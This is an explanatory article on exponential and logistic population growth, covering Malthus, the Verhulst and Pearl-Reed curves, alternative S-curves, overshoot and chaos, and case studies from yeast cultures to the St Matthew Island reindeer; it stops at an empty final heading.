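# Logistic growth, carrying capacity and the misuse of hockey-stick extrapolation

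## Exponential growth and the hockey-stick shape

Logistic growth is growth that starts out nearly exponential, slows as it approaches a ceiling and levels off there. The Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst proposed an equation for it in 1838, and scientists have since applied the equation to laboratory cultures, animal herds, nations, fisheries and oil. Ecologists call the population that an environment can support its carrying capacity; where such a limit holds, it is the ceiling of the curve. Hockey-stick extrapolation leaves ceilings out. It means taking a recent steep rise and continuing it as if nothing will slow it, and the name comes from the shape of the chart, a long flat shaft with a blade that turns up sharply at the end. (The "hockey stick" of climate science is a reconstruction of past temperatures and a different matter.)

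Forecasters have gone badly wrong by ignoring the limits on growth, and have also gone wrong by announcing a plateau from data collected too early to show one. The arithmetic of exponential growth makes both mistakes easier to understand.

### Constant percentages and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. Take a town of 1,000 people that grows by 2 per cent a year. In the first year it gains 20 people. By the time it has 100,000 people it gains 2,000 a year, although nothing has changed except how many people there are to have children. The yearly increase divided by the present population is the growth rate per head. Here it is 0.02, and it stays at 0.02 while the yearly increase itself keeps rising. If the population starts at N₀ and the growth rate per head is r, then after t years the population is

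N(t) = N₀ × (1 + r)^t

When growth is continuous instead of happening in yearly steps, the equation becomes dN/dt = rN, which means the speed of growth is proportional to the current size.

The doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to become twice as large. Setting N(t) equal to 2N₀ and solving for t gives ln 2 / ln(1 + r). Since ln 2 is about 0.693, and ln(1 + r) is very close to r when r is small, the doubling time is roughly 0.693 divided by r. This is why people usually estimate it by dividing 70 by the percentage rate. At 2 per cent a year, the town doubles about every 35 years. At 1 per cent it would take about 70 years, and at 7 per cent about ten. The rule becomes less accurate as rates rise. At 50 per cent a year, it gives 1.4 years, while the true doubling time is 1.71 years. At the rates usual for human populations, the error is too small to matter.

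Exponential growth is growth with a constant doubling time, and it can be slow. A population that grows by 0.1 per cent a year is growing exponentially, even though it takes 693 years to double.

### One series on two scales

The table follows the town through eleven doublings and gives the height of its curve on two charts, each 110 millimetres tall.

| Year | Population (rounded) | Height on an ordinary scale | Height on a logarithmic scale |
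|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.05 mm | 0 mm |
| 105 | 8,000 | 0.4 mm | 30 mm |
| 210 | 64,000 | 3.4 mm | 60 mm |
| 315 | 512,000 | 27.5 mm | 90 mm |
| 350 | 1,024,000 | 55 mm | 100 mm |
| 385 | 2,048,000 | 110 mm | 110 mm |

On an ordinary scale, equal heights stand for equal amounts. The town's curve stays close to the baseline for two centuries, then climbs through three quarters of the chart in the last 70 years. Equal heights on a logarithmic scale stand for equal ratios, so each doubling takes up the same 10 millimetres, whether the town grows from 1,000 people to 2,000 or from one million to two million. The curve becomes a straight line, and its steepness measures the growth rate. *Exponential growth* (2016), a textbook sidebar, has the same pair of charts for a start-up company whose sales begin at $1,000 and double every year. The company's sales grow by the same factor in 11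 years as the town's population does in 385, and the charts are identical apart from the labels on the axes.

A steepening curve on an ordinary scale does not show that the percentage rate of growth is rising. Willard Brinton gave this warning in his 1914 textbook on charts, which croton.news reproduces. Beside a chart of the American and European populations from 1800 to 1900, he cautioned that the increasing slope of the American curve did not in itself prove any increase in the percentage rate of growth.

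Dividing each value by the one before it shows whether the growth rate has changed. MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* does this for the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36. On an ordinary scale they bend upward much as an exponential does, but the ratio between successive values falls from 4 to 2.25, then to 1.78, 1.56 and 1.44. A curve that flattens on a logarithmic scale, as this one does, is growing more slowly than an exponential, and one that steepens is growing faster.

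The straight line also makes prediction easy. The second edition of Whipple's *Vital Statistics* (1923), a textbook for public health students, added a chapter on estimating the future population of cities and emphasized semi-log paper, which has a logarithmic vertical scale and an ordinary horizontal one. The forecaster plots the past censuses, lays a ruler along them and continues the line. "Straight-line extrapolation" of a population usually means extending this line, and the phrase makes the method sound more cautious than it is. Suppose someone extends the town's growth for another 350 years, starting when it was gaining 41,000 people a year. Adding 41,000 people every year, which is a straight line on an ordinary scale, gives a population of about 16 million, while extending the straight line on the logarithmic scale gives 2.1 billion.

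### Why the bend is always near the right-hand edge

In 2014 a chart of this shape circulated on social media as the most important in human history. The economist Cameron Murray responded in *Most important chart in human history* (2014) by plotting 2^(x/25), which doubles every 25 years indefinitely, over several thousand-year periods. Every plot had the same hockey-stick shape, and the upturn would have looked as prominent a thousand years ago as it does today.

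An exponential curve on a linear axis looks like a hockey stick because the last few doublings dwarf everything before them. One doubling before the end of the chart, the quantity was half its final height, and four doublings before the end it was a sixteenth. With a doubling time of 25 years, four doublings take a century, so a reader in 2014 would see the curve leave the baseline at around 1900. A reader in 1014, plotting the same formula up to that year, would have seen it happen at around 900. The values in the later chart are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, times larger, but scaling the vertical axis to fit the largest value hides the difference. An exponential curve has no bend of its own, and the apparent one marks no special date because its position depends on where the chart ends.

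*Why every moment looks like a turning point in exponential growth* cuts a similar curve into 20-year slices. Although the growth factor is 1.5 throughout, the slice ending in 1940 finishes almost vertically and later slices begin flat, as though growth had collapsed in between.

The latest doubling also dominates running totals. When yearly use of something grows exponentially, the amount used in one doubling time equals the amount used in all earlier history. From 1950 to 1970, world oil consumption had a doubling time of less than ten years. President Jimmy Carter pointed out in a 1977 speech that the world had used more oil in each of those two decades than in all earlier history.

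Murray draws two conclusions, which are not equally secure. One is that an exponential trend is no evidence that recent growth is unusual, since the percentage rate is the same at every point. That is true of exponentials, but real data can have a hockey-stick shape without being exponential. A reader fairly objected under the post that economic growth has been much faster since the industrial revolution than before it. Murray's plots show that the shape alone does not prove a break with the past, but a break may still have occurred. A logarithmic scale is a better place to look for one, because a rise in the growth rate still bends the line there.

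Murray's other conclusion, that the trend doesn't show how near a limit is, holds up better. In a French children's riddle, a water lily doubles in size every day and will smother its pond in 30 days, so it covers half the pond on day 29. This is alarming only because we know the size of the pond. In a lake a thousand times as large, the lily's growth curve would be the same up to day 29, but the lily would take about ten days longer to cover the water. The curve also doesn't show what will happen near the limit. Murray notes that the early part of a logistic curve, which slows down gently, can look very much like an exponential.

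People who judge exponential growth by eye tend to underestimate it, which is the opposite of the error made by a reader alarmed by a hockey stick. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) describes this tendency as systematic, with people perceiving the growth as linear, and reports that researchers have tried logarithmic scales as a remedy. A logarithmic scale removes the false bend, but it also makes the addition of a million people look no bigger than the addition of a thousand did several centuries earlier.

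### Malthus's two kinds of increase

The most famous argument about population contrasts exponential with straight-line growth. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English economist Thomas Robert Malthus held that unchecked population increases geometrically, by a constant ratio, while food increases only arithmetically, by a constant amount. If both start at 1, and every 25 years population doubles while food gains one unit, then after 225 years population stands at 512 and food at 10. Since people cannot live without food, something must hold their numbers down, and in the first edition Malthus named misery and vice. The philosopher William Godwin pointed out that labourers in civilised countries nevertheless seemed to live well above bare subsistence. Malthus's second edition added another check, "moral restraint", by which he meant marrying late and abstaining from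 sex until then. Spengler (2014), in *Malthus's Total Population Theory*, quotes the later formula, "moral restraint, vice, and misery", and complains that commentators have relied on such lines and overlooked other important passages of the *Essay*. Moral restraint matters a good deal to the argument because, if people can choose to have fewer children, growth can stop before hunger stops it.

In *On the Use and Abuse of Malthus* (2025), the historian Bret Devereaux accepts that general poverty must follow if population grows exponentially, resources grow linearly and time is unlimited, but he rejects those premises. Malthus was writing just as Britain entered a burst of rapid population growth, when deaths had begun to fall but births had not, and he took that unusual rate for a general one. Devereaux argues that earlier farming societies grew so slowly that a plague, an invasion or a better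 technique could arrive before they reached their limit. He grants that Malthus's mechanism sometimes operated, since wages in Europe were under pressure before the Black Death and often rose after it.

### Projections and forecasts

Malthus's figure of 512 people for every 10 rations is a projection of what would follow if certain assumptions held, not a forecast of what he expected to happen. *Population projections* (IPP, 2026) defines a projection as an if-then calculation from a known starting population and explicit assumptions about births, deaths and migration. Unlike a forecast, a projection is therefore correct by definition unless someone has made a mistake in the arithmetic, as *The need to rethink approaches to population forecasts* (Ahlburg and Lutz, 1999) observes.

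*Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, a paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, uses an exponential extrapolation as an upper bound rather than a prediction. World population was then passing 4 billion, and at that period's growth rate it would double twice, to about 15 billion, by 2050. The lower bound was 4 billion, for those who thought growth had already hit a ceiling, and the paper sets out to narrow the range between the two.

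Readers often take projections for forecasts, and the demographer Nathan Keyfitz thought that the agencies had to some extent relied on this. According to Keyfitz (1984), in *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting*, demographers did not distinguish carefully between the two words until the mid-1940s, when an unexpected rise in the birth rate embarrassed the offices that had published estimates. Demand was too strong for the offices to stop publishing, but they could shield themselves from blame by calling the numbers projections, while the public went on using them as forecasts. Keyfitz calls this a useful fiction. He also points out that ordinary statistics carry "implicit projections", because quoting a growth rate or a doubling time can lead readers to suppose that the rate will last. Canada's population grew by a record 2.7 per cent in 2022. Anyone who adds that this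 means a doubling in 26 years is assuming that the growth rate of one exceptional year will last for a generation.

Ahlburg and Lutz go further and call the distinction false. They argue that a demographer could publish any number of projections and must choose the central one because it seems the most likely to come true. This is persuasive for the middle variant of an official series, but it does not fit a calculation made to show where a trend would lead if it continued, such as Malthus's 512 to 10 or the 15 billion for 2050. Both are based on the assumption that the growth rate per head stays the same however large the population becomes.

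## How the logistic equation makes growth level off

The logistic equation assumes that the growth rate per head is highest when the population is tiny, falls in a straight line as numbers rise, and reaches zero at the carrying capacity. This linear decline gives the population curve its S-shape.

### Deriving the equation

Let N be the population, r the growth rate per head at tiny numbers and K the ceiling. A line that starts at r when N is zero and comes down to zero when N equals K has the formula r(1 − N/K). Multiplying this rate per head by the number of heads gives the growth of the whole population:

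dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left-hand side is the speed of growth in people per year. Without the bracket, the equation would describe exponential growth. The bracket is the share of K that is still unused, and it slows growth as the population rises. When the population is a hundredth of K, the bracket is 0.99 and barely slows growth. At half of K it halves the growth rate, and at K it stops growth. Above K the bracket is negative, so the population shrinks.

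Vandermeer and Goldberg (2003), in *Population Ecology*, define r as the birth rate minus the death rate, and crowding can change either. Suppose a nearly empty country has 40 births and 10 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, and each extra million inhabitants lowers the birth rate by 2 per thousand and raises the death rate by 1. Then r is 30 per thousand, or 3 per cent a year. At 10 million people both rates are 20 per thousand, so K is 10 million, and 200,000 births a year offset 200,000 deaths. The equation would be the same if each extra million lowered the birth rate by 3 and didn't affect the death rate. A logistic curve therefore cannot show whether hunger, disease or late marriage stopped the growth.

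The straight line is usually the simplest guess, but sometimes it follows from the way animals compete. Mallet (2012), in *The struggle for existence*, works through a case with nest boxes that each have room for one female. Parents stay where they are, while each young female flies to a random box and dies if it is occupied. Her chance of finding it empty falls in a straight line as the boxes fill, which gives the logistic equation. With 100 boxes, 0.5 young per female a year and a yearly death rate of 0.2, the population levels off at K = 60, well below the number of boxes. At that size, the females have 30 young a year, of which 12 find an empty box and replace the 12 adults that die.

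The equation also determines when growth is fastest. Its right-hand side multiplies out to rN − rN²/K, a parabola that is zero at N = 0 and N = K. A parabola peaks midway between its zeros, so growth is fastest at N = K/2, where it equals r × K/2 × 1/2, or rK/4 a year. This is the inflection point of the population curve. Until then, each year adds more people than the year before, although the growth rate per head falls from the start and reaches r/2 at the inflection point.

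The British statistician Udny Yule drew a test from this in a 1925 address. If a population's percentage growth is rising steadily, and no temporary disturbance explains the rise, the population cannot be following a single logistic curve. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) quotes the address at length.

### The solution and a worked example

Finding the population at a given date means solving the equation for N. Moving everything that contains N to one side gives dN / [N(1 − N/K)] = r dt. The left side splits into dN/N + dN/(K − N), and integrating both sides gives

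ln(N/(K − N)) = rt + constant

The fraction N/(K − N) is the population divided by the room that is left. Its logarithm rises in a straight line, so the fraction itself grows exponentially, at the full rate r, and never slows down. Writing N₀ for the population at the start and rearranging gives the logistic curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. As t increases, e^(−rt) shrinks towards zero, so N gets closer to K without reaching it.

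The table follows a population that starts at 1 million, with a ceiling of 10 million and an r of 3 per cent a year. It also shows continuous exponential growth from the same starting population at the same rate.

| Year | Logistic (millions) | Logistic growth per head | People added per year | Exponential (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.7% | 27,000 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.7 | 2.5% | 42,000 | 1.8 |
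| 50 | 3.3 | 2.0% | 67,000 | 4.5 |
| 73 | 5.0 | 1.5% | 75,000 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.9% | 64,000 | 20 |
| 150 | 9.1 | 0.3% | 25,000 | 90 |

After 150 years the exponential is ten times as high as the logistic, but after 20 years it is only 8 per cent higher. In practice the two would be even harder to tell apart, because an observer in year 20 would not know that r was 3 per cent. An exponential growing at 2.6 per cent a year matches the logistic population at the start and in year 20, and in between it is never off by much more than half a per cent. An ordinary census error would hide the difference. Extended to year 150, this exponential gives about 50 million people, while the logistic gives 9.1 million.

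The time that growth takes to level off depends only on r, so doubling K would not change it. Yule calculated that a logistic population takes 4.4/r years to grow from a tenth of its ceiling to nine tenths, which is about 146 years here. Growing from 1 per cent of the ceiling to 99 per cent takes 9.2/r years, or about three centuries. The curve is also symmetrical about its inflection point, so the population is as far below half the ceiling 50 years before that point as it is above half the ceiling 50 years after. Yule called this symmetry a limitation and thought that only experience could show how often real populations would follow it.

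### Five assumptions and how they fail

Anyone who applies the equation to a real population assumes that K stays fixed. Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015) reports the mathematician Joel Cohen's view that early estimates of the human limit failed because they made this assumption, when people can raise the limit by clearing land and inventing things. A rising K can prevent growth from levelling off. If K rises by 1 per cent a year while r is 3 per cent, the equation still slows growth as the population nears K, but the population settles at two thirds of K and keeps growing with it indefinitely.

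The brake must also respond at once to present numbers. Animals take time to mature and to starve, and a population that responds late can overshoot its ceiling. Species that breed in separate generations have a delay built in. For them, ThatsMaths' *The Logistic Map* (2023) gives a version of the equation that moves in steps:

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

In this formula, x is the population as a share of a maximum, and r is a multiplier per generation instead of a yearly percentage. When r is 3.2, the population settles into alternating between 51 and 80 per cent of the maximum. When r is closer to 4, the population can fluctuate chaotically, as the ecologist Robert May made widely known in 1976. The smooth equation is safer to use when each generation adds little to the total.

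A third assumption is that individuals are identical. The equation leaves out age and sex, although a country of young adults will have more births than one with the same number of pensioners. Combining groups that grow at different rates causes another problem. Suppose nine tenths of a population grow at 1 per cent a year and the remaining tenth at 4 per cent. The total grows at 1.3 per cent at first, but at 2 per cent after 50 years, because the faster group has become a larger part of it. The total therefore fails Yule's test even though neither group's growth rate has risen.

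The equation also leaves out migration. If 20,000 immigrants a year arrived in the country of the table, however crowded it was, the population would level off at 10.6 million, with deaths outnumbering births. The American biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, who applied the curve to the United States in 1920, argued in passages that Shulman reprints that people in a thinly settled country "urge friends to come from older countries" and that this pull weakens as the land fills. Crowding would then slow immigration in the same way that it slows births. That may preserve the shape of the curve, but r no longer measures births minus deaths, and the ceiling now depends partly on conditions abroad.

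Finally, the logistic equation assumes that growth per individual falls in a straight line as population density rises. Total growth plotted against density should then form a symmetrical parabola, but according to Mallet, the plot is often lopsided in nature, and only some single-celled organisms come close to logistic growth. He still defends the equation as a first approximation near K, which is reasonable because almost any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. The defence is much weaker for someone who wants to use the whole curve, from a hundredth of K up to K.

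### Curves that resemble the logistic

Growth can level off even if the growth rate per head doesn't fall in a straight line as the population rises. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) write this rate as a constant multiplied by a braking factor that falls from 1 when the population is tiny to 0 at the ceiling. Many such factors produce an S-curve, including the logistic one, 1 − N/K. The table compares it with the most common alternatives, not all of which fit this pattern.

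| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) | Symmetrical, with growth fastest at K/2 |
| Theta-logistic | dN/dt = rN(1 − (N/K)^θ) | Growth fastest above K/2 if θ is more than 1, below K/2 if θ is less than 1 |
| Gompertz | dN/dt = βN ln(K/N) | Growth fastest at 0.37K, then a long, slow approach to K |
| Logistic with an Allee effect | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1) | Decline to zero from any start below A, an S-curve up to K from higher starts |
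| Stacked logistics | N(t) = N₁(t) + N₂(t), each a logistic curve | A second rise on top of the first |

In the theta-logistic model, the exponent θ sets how early growth slows as the population rises. With θ = 1, the model is the ordinary logistic. With θ = 2, a population at half its carrying capacity has lost only a quarter of its maximum growth rate per head, so its growth stays closer to exponential for longer and then slows more abruptly.

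In the Gompertz curve, by contrast, the growth rate per head falls linearly with the logarithm of the population, so each doubling lowers it by the same amount. The solution is N(t) = K exp(−b e^(−βt)), where b depends on the starting population and β sets how quickly the population approaches the ceiling K. With the same starting population of 1 million, ceiling and initial growth rate of 2.7 per cent as the logistic population in the earlier table, a Gompertz population reaches 4.9 million after 100 years instead of 6.9 million.

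The choice between these curves changes the ceiling estimated from the point of fastest growth. If growth was fastest at 5 million people, the logistic gives a ceiling of 10 million, the theta-logistic with θ = 2 gives 8.7 million, and the Gompertz gives 13.6 million.

An Allee effect changes how a population grows at low density. In the logistic equation, the growth rate per head is highest when the population is smallest, but Mallet points out that animals at very low density may fail to find mates or to defend themselves as a group. In the table's version, A is a threshold below which the population dies out. Just above A, the growth rate per head rises with numbers before crowding brings it down again. Such a population can therefore fail Yule's test while it is small and still level off at a ceiling.

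Yule himself explained populations that did not fit a single logistic curve as following several, one stacked on another. He suggested that an agricultural country that starts to develop industry may pass from a slow logistic cycle to a faster one. If the second rise begins after the first has nearly finished, the chart shows a temporary plateau between them. If it begins earlier, the two merge into one long rise with a kink in it. In either case, the ceiling of the first curve is a poor estimate of the final level.

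### Verhulst, Pearl and Reed

Verhulst took up the problem through Adolphe Quetelet, the astronomer and statistician who had taught him mathematics. In 1835 Quetelet compared the obstacles to population growth with air resistance and held that they increase with the square of the speed at which the population tends to grow. Delmas (2004), in *Pierre-François Verhulst et la loi logistique de la population*, observes that Quetelet never put this into an equation. Verhulst made the obstacles depend on the size of the population instead of its speed of growth. He tried subtracting four different terms from exponential growth, proportional to p², p³, p⁴ and log p, where p is the population. The results were so similar that he kept the simplest, p², which makes growth per head fall in a straight line as the population rises. His data could not rule out the other three, including the p³ and p⁴ versions,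 which are theta-logistics with θ = 2 and θ = 3.

Verhulst finished this work in 1833 but did not publish it until 1838. In a longer 1845 memoir, he let the population grow exponentially until good land became hard to find, and slowed its growth only after that. Yule later thought the separate first stage unnecessary, since the start of a logistic curve is nearly exponential anyway. The memoir also introduced the name *logistique*, without explaining it. MacTutor's *Pierre François Verhulst* reports two guesses, that the name refers to army supply or that it comes from the French word *logis*, a dwelling. Shulman prefers a mathematical explanation, that the name comes from the logarithm Verhulst got when he wrote time as a function of population.

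The equation then dropped out of use. Yule blamed the statistics of the time, which were too poor to test it properly, while MacTutor cites doubts that Verhulst himself published in 1847 and Quetelet's criticism in his obituary of Verhulst. Bacaër (2011), in *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*, dates the rediscovery of Verhulst's work to the 1920s, but others had found the curve earlier. The biochemist T. Brailsford Robertson used it in 1908 to describe the growth of organisms, by analogy with a chemical reaction sped up by its own product, and A. G. McKendrick and M. Kesava Pai applied the equation to bacteria in 1911. Delmas cites the historian Sharon Kingsland's judgement that Robertson influenced Pearl, who probably did not yet know of Verhulst.

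In 1920 Pearl and Reed made growth proportional to the existing population and to the "still unutilized potentialities of population support", which gives Verhulst's equation again. Pearl acknowledged Verhulst in a footnote the following year. Pearl and Reed began their paper by rightly warning that fitting a curve to past data cannot by itself reveal the law behind them. They then listed the conditions a proper law should meet, including a start near zero, a single inflection point and an upper limit. Both the logistic and the Gompertz curve meet these conditions, so the list gives no reason to prefer either. Pearl nevertheless came to believe, as Mallet recounts, that he had discovered a physical law of population growth.

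### How K and r became standard

Neither Verhulst nor the Pearl and Reed paper of 1920 used the letter K as ecologists do now. In modern symbols, the older form of the equation is

dN/dt = N(r − αN)

where α measures how much each additional individual lowers the growth rate per head. The ceiling is r/α. Mallet traces the change to a textbook of medical statistics that Pearl published in 1930. Pearl's method of fitting the curve was to estimate the ceiling first and then r, so it suited him to have the ceiling in the equation as a separate quantity. W. W. Alpatov, who had worked with Pearl in the United States, took the method back to Moscow, where Georgii Gause used it in his experiments on competition between species. Gause's book of 1934 made this form familiar to ecologists. "Carrying capacity" was a separate term, which range managers used for the animals that a piece of land could support,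 until Eugene Odum's ecology textbook applied it to the top of the S-curve in 1953.

In 1963 the ecologist F. E. Smith wrote that the logistic equation was in most current ecology texts and almost all theories of fish and game management. He attributed this to its "mathematical simplicity and biological clarity", a phrase Brilhante, Gomes and Pestana quote in *Modeling Risk of Extreme Events in Generalized Verhulst Models*.

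Mallet disputes the clarity. Suppose a new disease in the country of the earlier example kills 6 people in every 1,000 each year, however crowded the country is. This lowers r from 3 to 2.4 per cent, and births and deaths now balance at 8 million people instead of 10 million. Because the equation shows K separately from r, a reader may wrongly expect the population to still reach 10 million, only more slowly. The ecologist Lev Ginzburg criticised the logistic equation in 1992 for lowering the ceiling in such cases, because he thought a ceiling should not depend on how fast a population grows. Mallet replies that the equation is sound and that the mistake is to treat K as independent of r. The arithmetic supports him, since each extra million people lowers the growth rate per head by 0.3 percentage points, which puts the ceiling at 3 divided by 0.3 before the disease arrives and 2.4 divided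 by 0.3 afterwards.

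## Where real populations level off, overshoot or crash

Micro-organisms in closed vessels come closest to the logistic curve. Populations of larger animals outdoors tend to fluctuate around a level instead of settling at it. Some herds have grown far beyond what their food could sustain and then starved.

### Cultures in closed vessels

In 1913 the biologist Tor Carlson published hourly measurements of the yeast in a laboratory culture. Pearl later fitted a logistic curve to them, with a ceiling of 665 units and an r of 0.54 per hour.

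| Hour | Yeast measured | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| 6 | 174.6 | 181.9 |
| 9 | 441.0 | 433.9 |
| 12 | 594.8 | 600.8 |
| 15 | 651.1 | 651.0 |
| 18 | 661.8 | 662.2 |

The curve is never off by much more than 4 per cent at these hours. The yeast grew fastest between the seventh and eighth hours, when it passed half of 665, the point at which logistic growth is fastest.

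In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause reported growing the single-celled animal *Paramecium caudatum*. He put five cells into a small tube with half a cubic centimetre of nutrient medium, counted the cells daily for six days and averaged 63 counts. Numbers levelled off at about 375 towards the fourth day. His fitted logistic curve has an r of 2.309 per day and gives 20 cells after one day, 137 after two, 319 after three and 369 after four. Traced back to the start, it gives two cells instead of the five he put in. Five cells growing at the fitted rate would have become about 45 within a day, so the real culture must have started slowly, and the equation has no term for a slow start.

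Pearl kept fruit flies in milk bottles with a layer of food and counted the adults at intervals. *Fish & Wildlife Population Ecology*, a set of University of Idaho course notes, describes the logistic fit to his flies as quite accurate and mentions reasonable fits for flour beetles. Around 1950, the geneticist James Sang objected that the food supply had not stayed constant, because fruit flies eat yeast, which itself grows on the food in the bottle. Pearl's counts also left out the larvae.

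These experiments removed most of what disturbs a population outdoors. The temperature and the size of the vessel stayed the same, no predators ate the animals, and none could leave or arrive. With K held steady, a population is likely to rise and then level off. Keeping the experiments short also helped produce this pattern, because a culture that gets no fresh food must eventually decline. Carlson's series stops at 18 hours. When Oscar Richards kept replacing the medium of a yeast culture in the 1920s, the yeast grew almost exponentially for longer. The ceiling therefore depended on how the experimenter fed the culture as well as on the size of the vessel.

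### Sheep in Tasmania

Colonists brought sheep to Tasmania in the early 1800s. In 1938 the ecologist James Davidson fitted a logistic curve to the size of the island's flock. The curve rises fastest in the mid-1830s and levels off at about 1.7 million sheep. The flock reached that level in the 1850s and fluctuated irregularly around it for the next eighty years, often by several hundred thousand animals.

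The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl-Verhulst logistic process* notes that some populations rise logistically and then fluctuate about K. It describes this with a random version of the equation, in which births and deaths happen by chance and crowding changes the odds. This randomness can matter a good deal in a small population but mostly cancels out in a large one, and a flock of 1.7 million would vary by only a few thousand. Droughts, disease and the price of wool are likelier causes of the swings in Tasmania. Farmers also decided how many animals to keep, so the ceiling was partly commercial.

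### How delay produces overshoot

Animals that were born in good years go on breeding after the food has begun to run short, and fat reserves postpone starvation. In 1948 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson put such a delay into the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − T)/K)

The brake now depends on the population T years ago. When the population first reaches K, the brake still reflects a smaller population, so growth continues. Later the brake reflects the peak, so the population keeps shrinking after it has dropped below K. The size of the swings depends on r multiplied by T. If the product is below 0.37, the population approaches K smoothly. Between 0.37 and 1.57, it overshoots, then swings around K by smaller and smaller amounts. Above 1.57, the swings never die out. With an r of 0.3 per year, a delay of 15 months causes a slight overshoot, and permanent cycles require a delay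 of more than five years.

The discrete logistic map has a delay built in, because growth over a whole step depends on the numbers at its start. Uchmański (2026), in *Why I don't like logistic equation?*, gives this form for populations with overlapping generations:

Nₜ₊₁ = Nₜ + rNₜ(1 − Nₜ/K)

Here r is the increase per head in one step when the population is tiny, so 0.5 means growth of 50 per cent. The equation is the map from the previous section with 1 + r as the multiplier, rescaled so that K is an equilibrium. The table shows a population with a K of 1,000 at low, middle and high growth rates. The last column repeats the high rate with one extra animal at the start.

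| Step | r = 0.5 | r = 2.2 | r = 2.8 | r = 2.8, one extra animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| 1 | 145 | 298 | 352 | 355 |
| 2 | 207 | 758 | 991 | 997 |
| 3 | 289 | 1,162 | 1,017 | 1,006 |
| 4 | 392 | 749 | 969 | 989 |
| 8 | 845 | 746 | 655 | 877 |
| 9 | 910 | 1,163 | 1,288 | 1,179 |
| 10 | 951 | 746 | 250 | 588 |
| 11 | 974 | 1,163 | 776 | 1,266 |
| 12 | 987 | 746 | 1,263 | 321 |

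At the low rate the population rises to K in an ordinary S-curve. At the middle rate it reaches 758 animals after two steps, which leaves room for 242 more. But the formula fixes growth for the whole next step at 2.2 × 0.242, or 53 per cent, which adds 403. The population overshoots, shrinks too far in response, and ends up alternating between 746 and 1,163. At the high rate it never repeats, and a difference of one animal at the start grows to more than 900 by step 12. This is chaos in the mathematical sense. The formula has no random element, but nobody could forecast the population far ahead without knowing its starting size exactly.

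The pattern depends on how the population behaves near K. If the population is a small distance d above K, the formula puts it about (1 − r)d above K one step later, where a negative value means below K. When r is below 1, the population approaches K smoothly from one side. When r is between 1 and 2, it jumps to the other side of K at every step but lands closer each time. Above 2, the jumps grow until the population settles into a cycle. In his 1976 article, May described how the cycle doubles in length as r rises, from two steps to four, then eight and so on, until chaos begins at an r of about 2.57.

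Counting in steps does not by itself cause overshoot. Winley (2011), in *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth*, derives another stepwise formula, whose values lie exactly on the smooth logistic curve:

Nₜ₊₁ = KRNₜ / (K + (R − 1)Nₜ), where R = e^r

In this version, crowding slows growth throughout the step, so the population never passes K, however large r is. Whether a species overshoots therefore depends on when crowding takes effect, which researchers cannot tell from a yearly census. Real populations seldom seem to grow fast enough to become chaotic. Michael Hassell, John Lawton and May estimated the dynamics of 28 insect populations in 1976 and found that nearly all tended to return to a steady level.

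### The reindeer of St Matthew Island

In August 1944 the US Coast Guard released 24 female and 5 male reindeer on St Matthew Island, 128 square miles of tundra and bare rock in the Bering Sea. The reindeer were meant as emergency food for the men at a radio station, who soon left. The island had no wolves. The Alaska Game Commission's *Caribou Management studies* (1958) reported that by 1957 the herd had grown by an average of 34 per cent a year, to about 1,350 animals in excellent condition. The biologist David Klein, who made that survey, returned in 1963 and counted 6,000 from helicopters, but in 1966 he found 42. Lee (2023) reproduces Klein's 1968 paper about the herd in *Note to File*.

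Nobody saw the die-off, but Klein could date it from the remains. The bones that a hunting party saw in August 1965 were already bleached and clean, and the size of the foetuses among them pointed to late February and March 1964. The empty marrow cavities showed that the animals had starved. Only one of the 42 survivors was known to be male, and it had stunted antlers. There were no young, and the herd later died out.

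The reindeer's winter food was mostly lichen, which grows very slowly. On neighbouring Hall Island, which had no reindeer, it formed a mat 8 to 12 centimetres deep. A new herd on such an island can live off many decades of accumulated growth, so for years it may eat far more than grows back without going hungry. By 1963, the mat on St Matthew's old winter range was seldom more than 1 centimetre deep and consisted of fragments that grazing and trampling had torn loose. Klein and Shulski (2009), in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming*, found that St Matthew had 6 per cent as much lichen as comparable parts of Hall Island in 1985, and 12 per cent in 2005. They attribute part of the delay to a warmer, drier climate with less fog. At that pace, full recovery would take more than three centuries.

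The herd's exponential growth left little time for a warning. From 1957 to 1963 it grew by about 28 per cent a year, doubling every 2.8 years. If each animal destroyed the same amount of lichen, half the lichen the herd would eventually strip was still there in late 1960. An older guideline that Klein cites allows at most 18 reindeer per square mile, or about 2,300 on the whole island. At that rate of growth, the herd would have passed this limit around 1959. It kept growing for another four years, to 47 per square mile.

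The logistic equation cannot reproduce what followed. With a ceiling of 2,300 and an r of 0.3 per year, a herd of 6,000 would shrink to about 4,200 in a year and never fall below 2,300. *Logistic Model*, an online ecology text, notes that because r governs decline above K as well as growth below it, the equation implies that slow breeders also die off slowly, for which there is no clear biological reason. Uchmański objects that a formula containing only the present density cannot distinguish a growing population from a declining one of the same density. The reindeer herd numbered 1,350 in 1957, when it was fat and growing, and must have passed the same number again in early 1964, when it was starving. A model would have to include the lichen supply to distinguish these two states.

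A forecaster who had only the counts from 1944, 1957 and 1963 would also have predicted badly, because the only logistic curve that passes through all three levels off at about 18,500 reindeer.

### Food or weather?

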